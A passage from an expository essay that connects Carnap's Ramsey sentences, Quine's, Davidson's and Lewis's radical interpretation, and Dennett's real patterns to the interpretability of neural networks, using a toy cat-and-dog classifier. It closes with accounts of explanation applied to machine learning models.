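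Frederick Suppe raised the more practical difficulty that correspondence rules include facts about how people measure things, so a better thermometer would seem to produce a new theory of heat. Lutz describes the rules as coming from theories other than the one under study, which suggests that a new thermometer changes the rules without changing the theory of heat. But *What's wrong with the semantic conception of scientific theories* points out that removing the rules from a theory altogether leaves it with no connection to experience, and theories about quite different things may then look the same.

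### The Ramsey sentence

A theory in Carnap's sense does two jobs at once. It makes claims about the world, and it gives meaning to its own theoretical terms. He separated the two with a device that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had described in 1929. To form the Ramsey sentence of a theory, one replaces each theoretical term with a variable and states that something exists which fits the description. For the theory of stones the result is:

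*There is a way of assigning positive numbers to stones such that heavier stones receive larger numbers, and stones that balance receive equal totals.*

The Ramsey sentence doesn't contain the word "mass", but it has all the observational consequences of the theory. For example, the theory implies that three stones can never form a loop in which each is heavier than the next. The Ramsey sentence implies this too, because numbers can't form a loop in which each is greater than the next. Carnap took the Ramsey sentence to express the theory's factual content.

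He expressed the other job in what philosophers now call the Carnap sentence, which for the stones is "If there is such a way of assigning numbers, then mass is one such way." Carnap regarded this as true by virtue of meaning, since it only specifies how to use the word "mass". The two sentences together are logically equivalent to the original theory.

The word "one" in the Carnap sentence matters because several assignments may fit the theory. Carnap later proposed to define a theoretical term as referring to an entity that fits the theory, without specifying which, while David Lewis preferred a definition that requires exactly one entity to fit. In the stones example, Lewis's definition would fail as long as both 3, 2 and 1 and 6, 5 and 1 remain possible. Lewis later stopped assuming that theories in general uniquely determine what their terms refer to.

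Lutz draws two consequences from the form of the Carnap sentence. First, the meaning of a theoretical term depends on everything the theory implies about observations, because the term receives a meaning only if the whole Ramsey sentence is true. If someone found three stones in a loop, no assignment of numbers would fit, and the theory would give "mass" no meaning. Second, two theories with conflicting observational consequences therefore cannot both give meaning to their terms. Readers often associate these ideas with Quine and Paul Feyerabend, usually considered opponents of Carnap.

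A theory's Ramsey sentence can seem to support fewer predictions than the theory itself. Suppose a theory claims only that everyone with a certain virus has a fever and that everyone with it has a rash. A doctor who accepts the theory and sees a patient with a fever has some reason to expect a rash. The Ramsey sentence states only that there is some property such that everyone who has it has a fever and a rash. This is true whatever the facts about illness are, because a property that nobody has would satisfy it, so it gives the doctor no reason to expect a rash. Israel Scheffler used an abstract version of this example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers it on Carnap's behalf. If "virus" already has a meaning from elsewhere in medicine, one has to include that larger theory when forming the Ramsey sentence. If it has no other meaning, the two claims never gave the doctor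 any reason to expect a rash. This answer seems right, but it means that one has to decide which claims belong to a theory before judging its factual content.

### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell had argued that science reveals only the structure of the world behind our perceptions. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman objected that a claim about structure alone amounts to hardly more than a claim about how many things there are.

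Suppose a theory describes four unobservable particles joined in a ring by bonds. Its Ramsey sentence states that some relation links four unobservable things in a ring. In the logic at issue, any set of ordered pairs is a relation. So for any four unobservable things, numbered 1 to 4, the set of pairs (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 1) is a relation that links them in a ring. The Ramsey sentence is therefore true as long as at least four unobservable things exist, whether or not any of them have bonds.

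Jeffrey Ketland proved a general result of this kind in 2004. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Ramsey sentence of a theory is true exactly when the theory fits everything observable and the number of unobservable objects is suitable. This result doesn't affect the prediction about loops of stones, which concerns observable things. But someone who believes in atoms usually thinks that chemistry describes how they are arranged and doesn't merely imply that there are enough of them.

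The permutation argument and Newman's objection both depend on the freedom to let a predicate stand for any set. Putnam and John Searle later used a similar freedom to argue that ordinary physical objects can count as running almost any computer program.

One of several replies, which Michael Friedman makes on Carnap's behalf, is to accept the result. Carnap used the Ramsey sentence to express what a theory implies about observable things, so it isn't a problem for him that the sentence expresses little else. Stathis Psillos argues that the objection does affect Carnap, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that Psillos misplaces the structural content, which Carnap put into the other half of the theory. Friedman's reply keeps Carnap consistent, but it also commits him to a view that many scientists would find hard to believe, that a theory which fits every possible observation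 can't be wrong about atoms, except perhaps about their number.

Those who want more than this can restrict the Ramsey sentence to natural relations, so that it is no longer trivial. Chemical bonding is a natural relation that explains how matter behaves, whereas the set of pairs above is an arbitrary list. But it is hard to say which relations are natural. Carnap tried something similar in 1928 with "founded" relations, and failed because he could not define foundedness in purely logical terms.

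Causation can also connect theoretical terms to the world. People may have fixed the reference of "tiger" by pointing at some tigers and applying the word to all animals of that kind. Nobody can point at an electron, but one could describe electrons as whatever causes certain tracks in a cloud chamber. This description needs refining, because electrons cause those tracks only together with the vapour and the apparatus. Psillos combines causal contact with a description of the properties that make something an electron. Carnap would probably have treated such additions as further theory and included them in a new Ramsey sentence.

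Dropping sentences altogether does not help either. On the semantic view, which replaced Carnap's among many philosophers, a theory is a family of structures rather than a set of statements. Bas van Fraassen, one of its main defenders, pointed out that the same equation describes how heat spreads and how a gas spreads. The structures match, so the difference must come from what people use them to represent. *What's wrong with the semantic conception of scientific theories* similarly argues that the semantic view inherits the problem of connecting theories to experience and does not solve it.

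### Dewar's alternative to translation

Dewar (2023), in *Interpretation and equivalence; or, equivalence and interpretation*, thinks that most philosophers of science tacitly accept an external account of interpretation, on which a theory's meaning comes from outside it. The interpreter matches each symbol with things or statements she already understands, as if she were translating a foreign book. Dewar instead proposes an internal account, on which she mainly works out the relations of meaning within the theory itself.

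*Equivalence and Convention* objects to the external picture because it suggests that any matching of symbols with contents is an interpretation somebody could give. People can state only the matchings they can specify in finitely many words, which are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and more time or ingenuity would not change this.

His other reason is that the picture gets the order of explanation wrong. Physicists became able to have thoughts about curved spacetime by learning to use the equations of general relativity. They did not start with a set of propositions and then discover that the equations expressed them. A translator from French into English already knows what "snow" means, but physicists had no earlier language into which they could have translated Einstein's theory.

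Dewar admits that he has no complete replacement for the picture he rejects. He suggests that interpreting a single theory means specifying its empirical content, that is, explaining how people apply it and what they should expect to observe. He claims that an interpreter can do nothing more to supply a theory's content, though he does not claim that the theory has no further content. If someone understands all the applications and still asks what the theoretical part means, the interpreter can only repeat it. This is a fair description of how most physicists learn about fields, though a student who asks what an electric field really is may find it unsatisfying.

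Comparing two theories also requires deciding whether they are different theories or the same theory in different notations. Dewar treats this decision as a recommendation, not a report of fact. In Newtonian mechanics, for example, the statement that the centre of mass of a group of particles is at rest could be a convention or a hypothesis. It is a convention, like the choice of a unit, if structures that differ only in a uniform motion of everything represent the same state of the world, and a hypothesis if they represent different states. No experiment within the theory can decide between these readings, so Dewar asks which one serves physics better.

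This approach weakens the permutation argument but doesn't fully answer it. Treating the original and the swapped interpretation as equivalent is often sensible in pure mathematics, but it would be a poor choice in zoology. Dewar borrows Lawrence Sklar's example of "all lions have stripes" and "all tigers have stripes". The two sentences have the same logical form, and exchanging one word translates either into the other, but only the second is true. Relations within a theory don't determine which animal it is about, so an internal account still depends on the empirical content that comes from people's dealings with lions and tigers.

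### The analogy with a neural network

Carnap and Hempel wrote about scientific theories, but their account can be extended to neural networks, which they never considered. The arithmetic of the cat-and-dog network is complete without any mention of animals. A bank could use the same four weights to screen loan applications by replacing the ear score with an income score, the snout score with a debt score, and "cat" with "approve". Every calculation would be the same, just as the same equation applies to both heat and gas.

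The network is about animals because people measured ears and snouts to produce its inputs and read its outputs as "cat" and "dog". The labels on the inputs and outputs act as observational terms. The neurons are more like theoretical terms, because they have no labels of their own but the arithmetic connects them to inputs and outputs that do. These connections rule out some labels for neuron A. "Dog detector" does not fit, because a higher activation in A counts towards "cat", but "evidence for a cat" and "ears that are pointed in relation to the snout" both fit. Similarly, researchers who have labelled a few hundred features of a sparse autoencoder in a language model have meanings for some of the model's states, and the connections between states limit what the others could mean.

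The scale of the network's activations is arbitrary, like the choice of a unit in measurement. If an engineer doubles all four weights, every activation doubles and every output stays the same. An activation of 1.6 in the original network then corresponds to 3.2 in the new one, so an interpreter should not treat the number itself as important.

The likeness between theories and networks does not extend to definitions. Carnap gave up explicit definitions because the observational terms scientists already understood were not sufficient to define the theoretical ones. A network's inputs are always sufficient to define its activations, because the network computes every activation from them. Neuron A's activation is 2*e* − *s*, or zero if that is negative, for every possible animal. In a language model, the corresponding definition would involve billions of multiplications, too many for anyone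 to use, but it would still determine the activation completely. Someone who interprets a network therefore already has a definition and wants a shorter description in familiar words, which may be only approximately right.

Carnap admitted only structures that make a theory's sentences true, and this requirement did the most to narrow down the meaning of "mass". A network also differs from a theory because it contains no sentences. Its arithmetic is a procedure, and 1.6 is a result, not a claim about anything. An interpreter could use accuracy instead, by preferring labels under which the network's outputs are correct, but that standard is too easy to meet. If she reads the output "cat" as "an animal whose ear score is more than four thirds of its snout score", the network never makes a mistake.

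Almost everyone would reject this reading, because the developers trained the network to recognise cats, and it makes a mistake when it labels a long-snouted cat "dog". An adequate interpretation has to allow for such errors. A speaker in the online dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* complains that most interpretability research does not handle this standard problem about representation. The developers' purpose offers a way to handle it for the network's outputs. But nobody had a purpose in mind for neuron A, so the developers' purpose for the outputs cannot show that an activation of 1.6 is ever a mistake.

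## How could one work out what a stranger means and believes from scratch?

A speaker can be mistaken in a way that neuron A apparently cannot. If a woman points at a fox and says "dog", she may have taken the fox for a dog, or she may speak a dialect in which "dog" covers foxes too. People who share her language can usually tell which. W. V. Quine, Donald Davidson and David Lewis each asked how an interpreter who started with no knowledge of the speaker's language or beliefs could tell. They limited what the interpreter knows at the start because they hoped to find out which facts, if any, make it true that a person means or believes one thing and not another, rather than to help linguists in the field. An interpretation here assigns meanings to a person's sentences and, for Davidson and Lewis, beliefs and desires to the person as well.

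### Quine's translator

In 1960 Quine imagined a translator who meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "Gavagai", and the translator writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a first guess. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how she could test this guess. Once she thinks she knows the words for "yes" and "no", she asks "Gavagai?" when a rabbit of another colour appears, and the speaker says yes. She asks again when an owl appears, and the speaker says no.

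The linguist's only evidence is what the speaker assents to and dissents from, and in what circumstances. Quine allowed her nothing else because he thought meaning involves nothing beyond what people can observe of each other's behaviour. Two sentences have the same "stimulus meaning", in his terms, if the same sensory stimulations prompt people to accept or reject them, as with "Gavagai" and "Lo, a rabbit".

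Suppose a second translator writes "Lo, an undetached rabbit part". An undetached rabbit part is present whenever a rabbit is, so the speaker's answers fit this translation equally well. The answers also fit "Lo, a brief stage in the life of a rabbit". The translators agree about when the speaker will say "Gavagai" but disagree about what the word refers to.

A translator could point at the rabbit's ear, then at its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. Whether a yes shows that the word refers to whole rabbits, rather than to parts such as ears and feet, depends on how she has translated the speaker's expression for "is the same as". If it means "belongs to the same rabbit as", a speaker who talks about rabbit parts would also say yes. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen this kind of test. Christopher Hookway defended Quine by arguing that a translator can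 always adjust another part of the translation, however unnatural the result.

### From underdetermination to indeterminacy

The rabbit example shows that the evidence underdetermines the translation, because several translations fit it. Quine drew the stronger conclusion that translation is indeterminate, so that no fact makes one of them right. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence underdetermines every scientific theory, and that nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables or trees. Quine replied that translation has a problem of its own. His argument runs roughly as follows:

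1. Several complete theories of nature may fit all possible observations. But someone who has adopted one of them thereby accepts its account of what the facts are.
2. Physical facts fix all other facts. Once the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas is settled, for example, so is the gas's temperature.
3. The physical facts that bear on translation are facts about what speakers are disposed to assent to and dissent from.
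4. Two translators who hold the same theory of nature and agree about all these dispositions can still attribute different theories to the speaker, as long as the theories agree about everything observable.
5. So the physical facts do not fix the translation, and by step 2 there is no further fact that could.

Step 3 is the easiest to reject. Someone may agree that physical facts fix everything and still think that processes in the speaker's brain are relevant to what she means. Robert Kirk raised a different difficulty. If the dispositions in step 3 are the only facts about translation, and they do not settle it, then translation is already indeterminate and the underdetermination of scientific theories adds nothing to the argument. If there are other relevant facts, the conclusion does not follow.

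Simon Blackburn and John Searle, among others, objected that the argument also applies to one's own language. There would then be no determinate answer to whether I am talking about rabbits or rabbit parts, although I seem to know perfectly well. This objection makes the conclusion hard to believe, but it does not identify a faulty step in the argument. Quine thought that translators have good practical reasons to choose "rabbit", since it makes conversation easier. He only denied that those reasons reveal a fact about the speaker.

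### Davidson's theory of truth

Rawling explains the difference between translating and interpreting with a person who knows that a certain French sentence translates a certain German one but understands neither. Davidson wanted to describe what someone knows who does understand. In his account of radical interpretation, which he published in 1973, the interpreter constructs a theory that gives the conditions under which each of the speaker's sentences is true. For a tiny part of German, it could consist of four statements:

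- "Schnee" refers to snow.
- "Gras" refers to grass.
- "ist weiss" is true of white things.
- "ist grün" is true of green things.

If we add the rule that a sentence is true when its predicate is true of what its subject refers to, the theory implies that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. It also covers "Gras ist weiss", which is false but meaningful. Such a theory can cover an unlimited number of sentences with a limited set of rules, which is why Davidson thought it a good model of what speakers know.

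Davidson took the form of his theory from Tarski, who assumed that we can recognise a correct translation and used this to define truth. Davidson instead assumed that we understand truth and used it to find out what sentences mean. He therefore could not simply require that the two halves of a statement like "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white" mean the same. But if they need only agree in truth value, then "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is green" is also acceptable, because snow is white and grass is green.

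Davidson relied on the rest of the language to exclude such results. A theory could produce this one by assigning "Schnee" to grass and "ist weiss" to green things. But German speakers also say "Das ist Schnee" when they point at snow. Since the same words turn up in many sentences, a theory that gives a word a strange meaning will usually conflict with how people use it elsewhere.

For Davidson, the interpreter's evidence is that a speaker holds certain sentences true at certain times. Holding a sentence true is already a psychological attitude, so Davidson allowed the interpreter somewhat more evidence than Quine did. But as Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas point out in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, an interpreter may know that someone holds a sentence true without knowing which truth it expresses. For example, if a man nods at a notice in a script we can't read, we may be able to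 tell that he agrees with it without knowing what it says.

### Belief, meaning and charity

People hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson concluded that the interpreter has to work out both at once, since she cannot start with detailed knowledge of either. Suppose a man regularly calls emeralds "blue". This may be because he means green by "blue" and is right about emeralds, or because he means blue and is wrong about their colour.

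Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, under which the interpreter treats the speaker as a rational person whose beliefs are mostly like the interpreter's own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the principle into two parts. Roughly, coherence means that the speaker's beliefs should fit together, and correspondence means that they should mostly be right about the speaker's surroundings. If a woman says "Es regnet" whenever it rains near her, the interpreter assumes that she has noticed the rain and infers that the sentence is about rain. Without some such assumption, the sentence could mean that the sun is shining, if her beliefs about the weather were strange enough.

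A charitable interpreter can still find some statements false. The woman might say "Es regnet" when water runs down the window, then take it back when she sees a gardener with a hose. The interpreter makes better sense of her by concluding that she briefly mistook the water for rain than by translating the sentence as "Water is running down the window." That translation would make her first remark true but leave her with no reason to withdraw it.

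Charity does not always leave a single interpretation either, as Rawling notes. Davidson accepted that an interpreter may read the man with the emeralds either way, as long as she keeps to that reading. He also accepted that "Rome" could refer to an area a hundred miles south of Rome if the interpreter shifts every predicate to match, as in the earlier exchange of Paris and Rome. He compared choosing between such interpretations to choosing between Fahrenheit and centigrade, which casts no doubt on the reality of temperature.

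The comparison works well for the shifted Rome, since every sentence keeps its truth value. It is less convincing for the emeralds, because the man's statement is true if he means green and false if he means blue. Converting a temperature from one scale to the other never makes a correct reading incorrect. Davidson could answer that what matters is the whole combination of meaning and belief, but that will not satisfy people who want to know whether the man is wrong about emeralds.

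### Two unknowns in one choice

Davidson compared this problem with one in decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, where an action depends on both what a person thinks likely and what she wants. Suppose a woman carries an umbrella, an inconvenience she counts as a loss of 2. She may hate getting wet, counting a soaking as a loss of 10, and think the chance of rain is 0.3. Her expected loss without the umbrella is then 0.3 × 10 = 3. Or she may mind less, counting a soaking as a loss of 5, but put the chance of rain at 0.6. Her expected loss is then 0.6 × 5 = 3. In both cases, carrying the umbrella is the smaller loss.

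Changing the umbrella's weight would not separate the two interpretations, because under both she would carry it at any cost below 3 and leave it at home at any cost above 3. An observer needs choices that depend on either how likely she thinks rain is or how much she dislikes it, but not both. All prices and prizes in the table use the same units.

| Choice | She hates getting wet (0.3 and 10) | She expects rain (0.6 and 5) |
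|---|---|---|
| Carry an umbrella at a cost of 2 | Yes, to avoid an expected loss of 3 | Yes, to avoid an expected loss of 3 |
| Pay 4 for a ticket that wins 10 if it rains | No, because the ticket is worth 3 to her | Yes, because the ticket is worth 6 to her |
| Pay 7 for an umbrella when it is already pouring | Yes, to avoid a loss of 10 | No, because she would lose only 5 |

The ticket tests what she believes, because its prize has nothing to do with getting wet. Once it is pouring, she is certain of rain whatever she thought before, so offering to sell her an umbrella then tests what she wants.

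Even these choices do not rule out every rival interpretation. A third woman could have the same losses as the one who hates getting wet, but care half as much about everything in wet weather and 1.75 times as much in dry weather. She puts the chance of rain at 0.6. If she bought the ticket and it rained, she would gain 6, which counts as 3 for her. If it stayed dry, she would lose 4, which counts as 7. Her expected result is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 7 = −1, so she declines. The woman who hates getting wet reaches the same figure, because 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 4 = −1.

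The agreement holds because 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and 0.4 × 1.75 = 0.7, so the unusual values cancel the difference in probability in every choice that depends on whether it rains. To exclude the third woman, an interpreter who sees only choices must assume that people do not normally care less about money because it is raining. That is an assumption about what it is reasonable to want, so the interpreter needs something like charity for desires as well as beliefs.

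### Lewis and the facts about Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) gave the interpreter far more evidence. He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the masses and charges of his particles. We also know his physical history and what he would do in other circumstances. From these facts we have to work out Karl's beliefs and desires, both as we would express them and as he would, and what his sentences mean.

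Chalmers (2025) extends the programme to AI systems in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, and says that Davidson's interpreter starts from behavioural evidence and Lewis's from physical evidence. Lewis's interpreter does start from the physical facts, but she also isn't told which sentences Karl holds true, as Davidson's interpreter would be. She knows only which sounds he makes and what causes them. Similarly, she knows how Karl's fingers move along a piece of paper but not that he is signing a cheque.

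Lewis proposed six constraints on a solution:

- **Charity.** Karl believes and desires what he ought to by our standards, with allowance for his circumstances. In Lewis's improved version, a single method of learning from experience should lead roughly from our evidence to our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to his. The two sets of desires should likewise come from shared basic values.
- **Rationalization.** Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for his bodily movements. In the terms of decision theory, he does what has the highest expected value for him.
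- **Truthfulness.** Karl takes part in a convention of speaking truthfully. If "lionlay!" is true when a lion is present, he wants to say it only then, and he expects a lion when others say it.
- **Generativity.** A finite and preferably simple set of rules determines the meanings of his sentences.
- **Manifestation.** His beliefs normally show in what he could be brought to say, unless he has a reason to deceive or keep a secret.
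- **Triangle.** He has the same beliefs and desires whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis took these constraints from common sense about people, which he regarded as a theory with "belief", "desire" and "meaning" as its theoretical terms. A set of states counts as someone's beliefs and desires if it more or less fits that theory, much as an assignment of numbers counted as mass if it fitted the theory of stones. He kept new scientific findings out of the constraints because he thought adding them would change the subject from belief, desire and meaning to something else.

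Lewis also preferred to work in a different order from Davidson. His interpreter first uses charity and rationalization to find Karl's beliefs and desires, treating speech as one kind of behaviour among others. She then works out what Karl's sentences mean, and finally states Karl's attitudes in Karl's own language. Lewis suspected that Davidson's problem might be badly indeterminate on its own, because it left out so much that people reveal without speaking. If Karl takes an umbrella every time dark clouds gather, we have evidence of what he thinks about clouds before we know a word of his language.

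If Karl is the one with the umbrella, Lewis's interpreter does not need anyone to offer him a ticket, because the physical facts already include what he would do if someone did. They also include the weather forecast he saw that morning. If the forecast gave a 0.3 chance of rain and Karl learns from experience as we do, charity favours interpreting him as believing the chance is 0.3 rather than 0.6. This could exclude the rival whose choices never reveal her belief, since that belief would not fit her evidence. But the answer then depends on what we consider a reasonable response to a forecast, and Lewis accepted that the interpreter has to use her own standards.

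### How much indeterminacy remains

Lewis distinguished several ways the solution might fail to be unique. He conceded to Quine that the truth conditions of whole sentences do not settle how to divide the sentences into meaningful parts. He also conceded that sometimes no interpretation fits all the constraints, and different compromises are equally good. One of his examples is a compulsive thief with confused desires, whose case may have no exact answer.

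Lewis refused to accept that two interpretations could fit every constraint perfectly and still differ on what Karl believes, wants or says. If anyone proved that this could happen, Lewis would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. This is somewhat better than simply shielding the theory from every counterexample, because a missing constraint would have to be something we already accept about people, so he could not just invent one.

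Lewis later made an addition that shows how hard that standard is to keep. Suppose that "grue" applies to green things until some future date and to blue things afterwards. A speaker's past use of "green" fits both green and grue. Lewis proposed that, among meanings that otherwise fit, the correct one picks out the more natural property, which here is green. By the same rule, "gavagai" refers to rabbits and not to undetached rabbit parts. Most people would agree with both verdicts, but the claim that some properties are more natural than others is about the world in general, and is less obviously common sense about people.

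### Revealing attitudes or making them up

An ideal interpreter's success might only reveal attitudes that Karl has whether or not anyone could interpret him. Alternatively, having those attitudes might consist in being interpretable in that way. On this second, constitutive view, the best interpretation of Karl cannot be wrong about his attitudes, just as a jury in a valid trial cannot be wrong about whether it has convicted a defendant, even though it can be wrong about whether she committed the crime. Actual interpreters can still make mistakes, because they may miss evidence or fail to find the best interpretation.

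Lewis took the constitutive view. He said his real question was how the physical facts determine the facts about Karl's mind, rather than how we could find out about his mind. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he called the best scheme of interpretation "ipso facto correct". He also changed the requirement so that the scheme should do the best job overall for everyone of Karl's kind, even if it does less well for Karl himself.

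Lewis's example was a mass-produced calculator. In working calculators of this model, a certain hardware state means that a particular number is stored in register 17. In one defective calculator, the state has unusual effects, so that machine, considered alone, gives us no reason to interpret the state as storing the number. Lewis still thought it right to say that the number is stored there, because that is what the state means in calculators of this kind. An individual state can therefore misfire, which was not possible for neuron A. This approach also raises the question of which group counts as Karl's kind, and Lewis admitted that different answers could make Karl's attitudes indeterminate.

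Davidson's argument for the constitutive view is more open to objection. He argued that an interpreter has to treat a speaker as largely coherent and rational, and he drew conclusions from this about the nature of thought, including that only creatures in communication with others can think. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* questions this step. A detective may be unable to solve a case unless the thief left fingerprints, but it doesn't follow that every thief leaves them. Davidson also needs the claim that an interpreter could discover everything about a person's mind.

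### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett started from the fact that people predict each other very successfully by attributing beliefs and desires. He distinguished three ways of predicting a system. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, one relies on what it was built to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent and works out what it would do, given what it believes and wants. The London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark* notes that Dennett sometimes applied the intentional stance even to a thermostat. The gain there is slight, because we can predict a thermostat just as well from the rule "it turns on the heating below 20 degrees", whereas nobody has a comparably short rule for a person.

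In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett asked whether the attitudes we attribute in this way are real. He began with a rectangle of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Listing every dot as black or white takes 900 bits. But if each row has ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, a much shorter description will do, even if it has to list a few exceptions. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found it. If the dots are completely random, no shorter description exists and there is no pattern.

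His next example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell will be off. If the only cells on are three in a horizontal line, the end cells have one neighbour on and go off, the middle cell has two and stays on, and the cells directly above and below it have three and come on. The line is now vertical, and one step later it will be horizontal again.

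More complicated groups of cells appear to move across the grid, and in principle someone could build a computer out of them and program it to play chess. An observer could then predict the grid by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, or by asking what a good chess player would do next. The second method would take far less work, though it would sometimes be wrong because the program may play badly. Dennett thought that beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in human behaviour. We can predict that someone will duck when a brick flies at him without tracing signals through his nerves.

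Fodor thought that such a pattern would be real only if matching structures in the brain produced it. Dennett disagreed, because evolution and learning can make behaviour approximate a sensible rule even if the rule is not written down anywhere. A bird's wing, for example, conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them.

Dennett also accepted that two people may find different patterns in the same data. Jones might use a simple pattern and expect many exceptions, while Brown uses a complicated one with fewer. Dennett saw no need for a fact that makes one of them right if both can win money by betting on what comes next. This is plausible for dots, where each description can be as accurate as its user expects. It is harder to accept if Jones thinks a colleague wants to help him and Brown thinks she wants Jones's job.

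Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, argued that the notion of a pattern is too weak for this purpose and that Dennett avoided explaining exactly how patterns of belief relate to physical processes. Millhouse (2021) proposed a stricter test, under which a physical system properly has a pattern if a short program can faithfully interpret the system as having it. This test would exclude interpretations that work only because the interpreter has written out a long list of arbitrary pairings.

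### The lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block raised a well-known objection to any view that bases attitudes or intelligence on behaviour alone. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible course of a conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a message, the machine finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the stored reply. It could talk as well as a person, but it never works anything out. If being interpretable as a believer were enough for having beliefs, this machine would apparently have them.

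One reply is that such a machine could not exist. Even if people could choose from only 1,000 messages at each turn, the machine would need more than 10³⁰ entries to handle a conversation in which they sent ten messages. This may reassure an interpreter who wants to know whether the people she meets have thoughts, but it does not help someone who holds that beliefs consist in a pattern of behaviour, because that claim should also cover machines that nobody could build.

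Another reply is that the intelligence belongs to the people who wrote the entries. The machine's answers make sense because of the writers' choices, so an interpreter who looked for beliefs would find the writers' beliefs. This seems right about where the answers' coherence came from, but accepting it means granting that the machine can behave like a believer without being one, which is what Block wanted to show.

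A more promising reply is to let the interpreter look inside. Lewis's evidence includes the table, but none of his six constraints explicitly prohibits one, and most of them concern behaviour, speech and the evidence a person has received. To rule out the table, he needs the claim, made in his postscripts, that beliefs are inner states with certain causal roles. Karl's belief that it will rain can make him take an umbrella, cancel a picnic and answer "yes" when someone asks whether it will rain. The machine has no single state that does all this. Someone could change its reply about the umbrella without changing its replies about the picnic.

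Dennett cannot give this answer so easily if the pattern in behaviour is all that matters, because the machine's conversation has the same pattern as a person's. Anyone who gives this answer must accept that two strangers could behave alike in every situation and still differ in what they believe, or in whether they believe anything. Quine's translator could not tell them apart, because he had only assent and dissent to go on.

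## Is interpreting a machine learning model the same as explaining it?

Researchers usually know far more about a neural network than Quine's translator knew about the speaker, because they can read every weight and activation. In the cat-and-dog network, they can explain that an animal with an ear score of 0.9 and a snout score of 0.2 gets the output "cat" because neuron A computes 1.6, neuron B computes 0, and the network outputs "cat" whenever A's value is larger. This calculation counts as interpreting the network under some meanings of "interpret" but not others, and researchers have never agreed on which meaning to use.

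### A term without a settled meaning

Computer scientists called some models interpretable long before neural networks became successful. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, found this usage in a standard textbook, which praises linear models for describing how the inputs affect the output. The spread of neural networks made the word more important and less clear. In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim called for a more rigorous notion of interpretability. A year later, Zachary Lipton complained that few papers explained exactly what interpretability was or why it mattered, and concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas.

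*Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022) recounts Lipton's distinction between transparency and post-hoc interpretability. A model is transparent if people understand how it works, as when someone follows the sums in neurons A and B. Post-hoc interpretability comes from techniques that relate a finished model's outputs to its inputs without finding out how it works. For example, someone might try out inputs until she finds that the output is "cat" when three times the ear score exceeds four times the snout score.

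Other definitions differ on what people should understand. For Biran and Cotton (2017), a system is interpretable if a person can understand its operations. For Murdoch and colleagues (2019), interpretability means extracting relevant knowledge about relationships that are in the data or that the model has learned. An engineer who could follow the network's arithmetic without knowing what the scores measured would understand it in Biran and Cotton's sense, but would learn nothing about animals. If a zoologist learned from the network that cats have shorter snouts than dogs, that would count as interpretation for Murdoch and colleagues, even if she knew nothing about how neural networks work.

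### Four ways to explain an output

Philosophers of science have developed theories of explanation since the late 1940s. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that computer scientists did not need to invent their own, because four existing accounts already apply to neural networks.

| Account | How it explains | Ordinary example | The cat-and-dog network |
|---|---|---|---|
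| Deductive-nomological | Deduces the event from at least one law and some particular facts | Magnets attract ferrous metals, and someone brought a magnet near a steel ball, so the ball moved | The weights, the rule for choosing an output and the two scores together imply "cat" |
| Inductive-statistical | Derives the event's probability from a statistical law and some facts | A mutation in the BRCA1 gene raises the probability of breast cancer, and the patient has the mutation | Facts about the training and the data make it probable that the label is correct |
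| Causal-mechanical | Traces the causal processes that led to the event and their interactions | Headphones cancel noise because an inverted sound wave interferes with the original | The scores pass through the neurons, and the results meet in the final comparison |
| New mechanist | Identifies the parts and activities that regularly produce the phenomenon, without gaps | Ribosomes and other molecules build a protein step by step | The inputs, the two neurons and the comparison produce an output in that order |

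Erasmus and colleagues applied all four accounts of explanation to a network that classifies the density of breast tissue, a risk factor for cancer. Its developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms. Its classifications matched those of experts 77% of the time with four density categories, and 87% of the time with only two, dense and non-dense. A deductive explanation of a single result would list every weight in the network's eighteen layers and every value in the image. No doctor could follow it, but it would still be a valid deduction from true premises.

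Erasmus and colleagues conclude that complexity never makes a phenomenon less explainable. If an event follows from one law, it also follows from a longer list of laws that together imply the first, and a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism. They argue that more accurate models, which many researchers believe are harder to explain, are only harder to understand, because understanding also depends on the person. The philosopher Henk de Regt, for example, holds that a scientist understands a theory only if she can recognise roughly what follows from it without calculating exactly. This notion of understanding is broader than Dilthey's, since it applies to a pendulum as well as to the builder of a castle.

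The deductive account counts too many things as explanations to support this conclusion alone. If we know that neuron A computes 2*e* − *s*, that its activation is 1.6 and that the snout score is 0.2, we can deduce that the ear score is 0.9. This deduction has the required form, but the activation doesn't explain why the animal has pointed ears. Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge this well-known difficulty, and Räz adds that fitting the deductive pattern does not show that an explanation is good. The causal and mechanist accounts avoid the difficulty because the ears affect the activation and not the other way round. These accounts also apply to every network, so they still support the claim that networks are explainable.

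### Interpretation as work on an explanation

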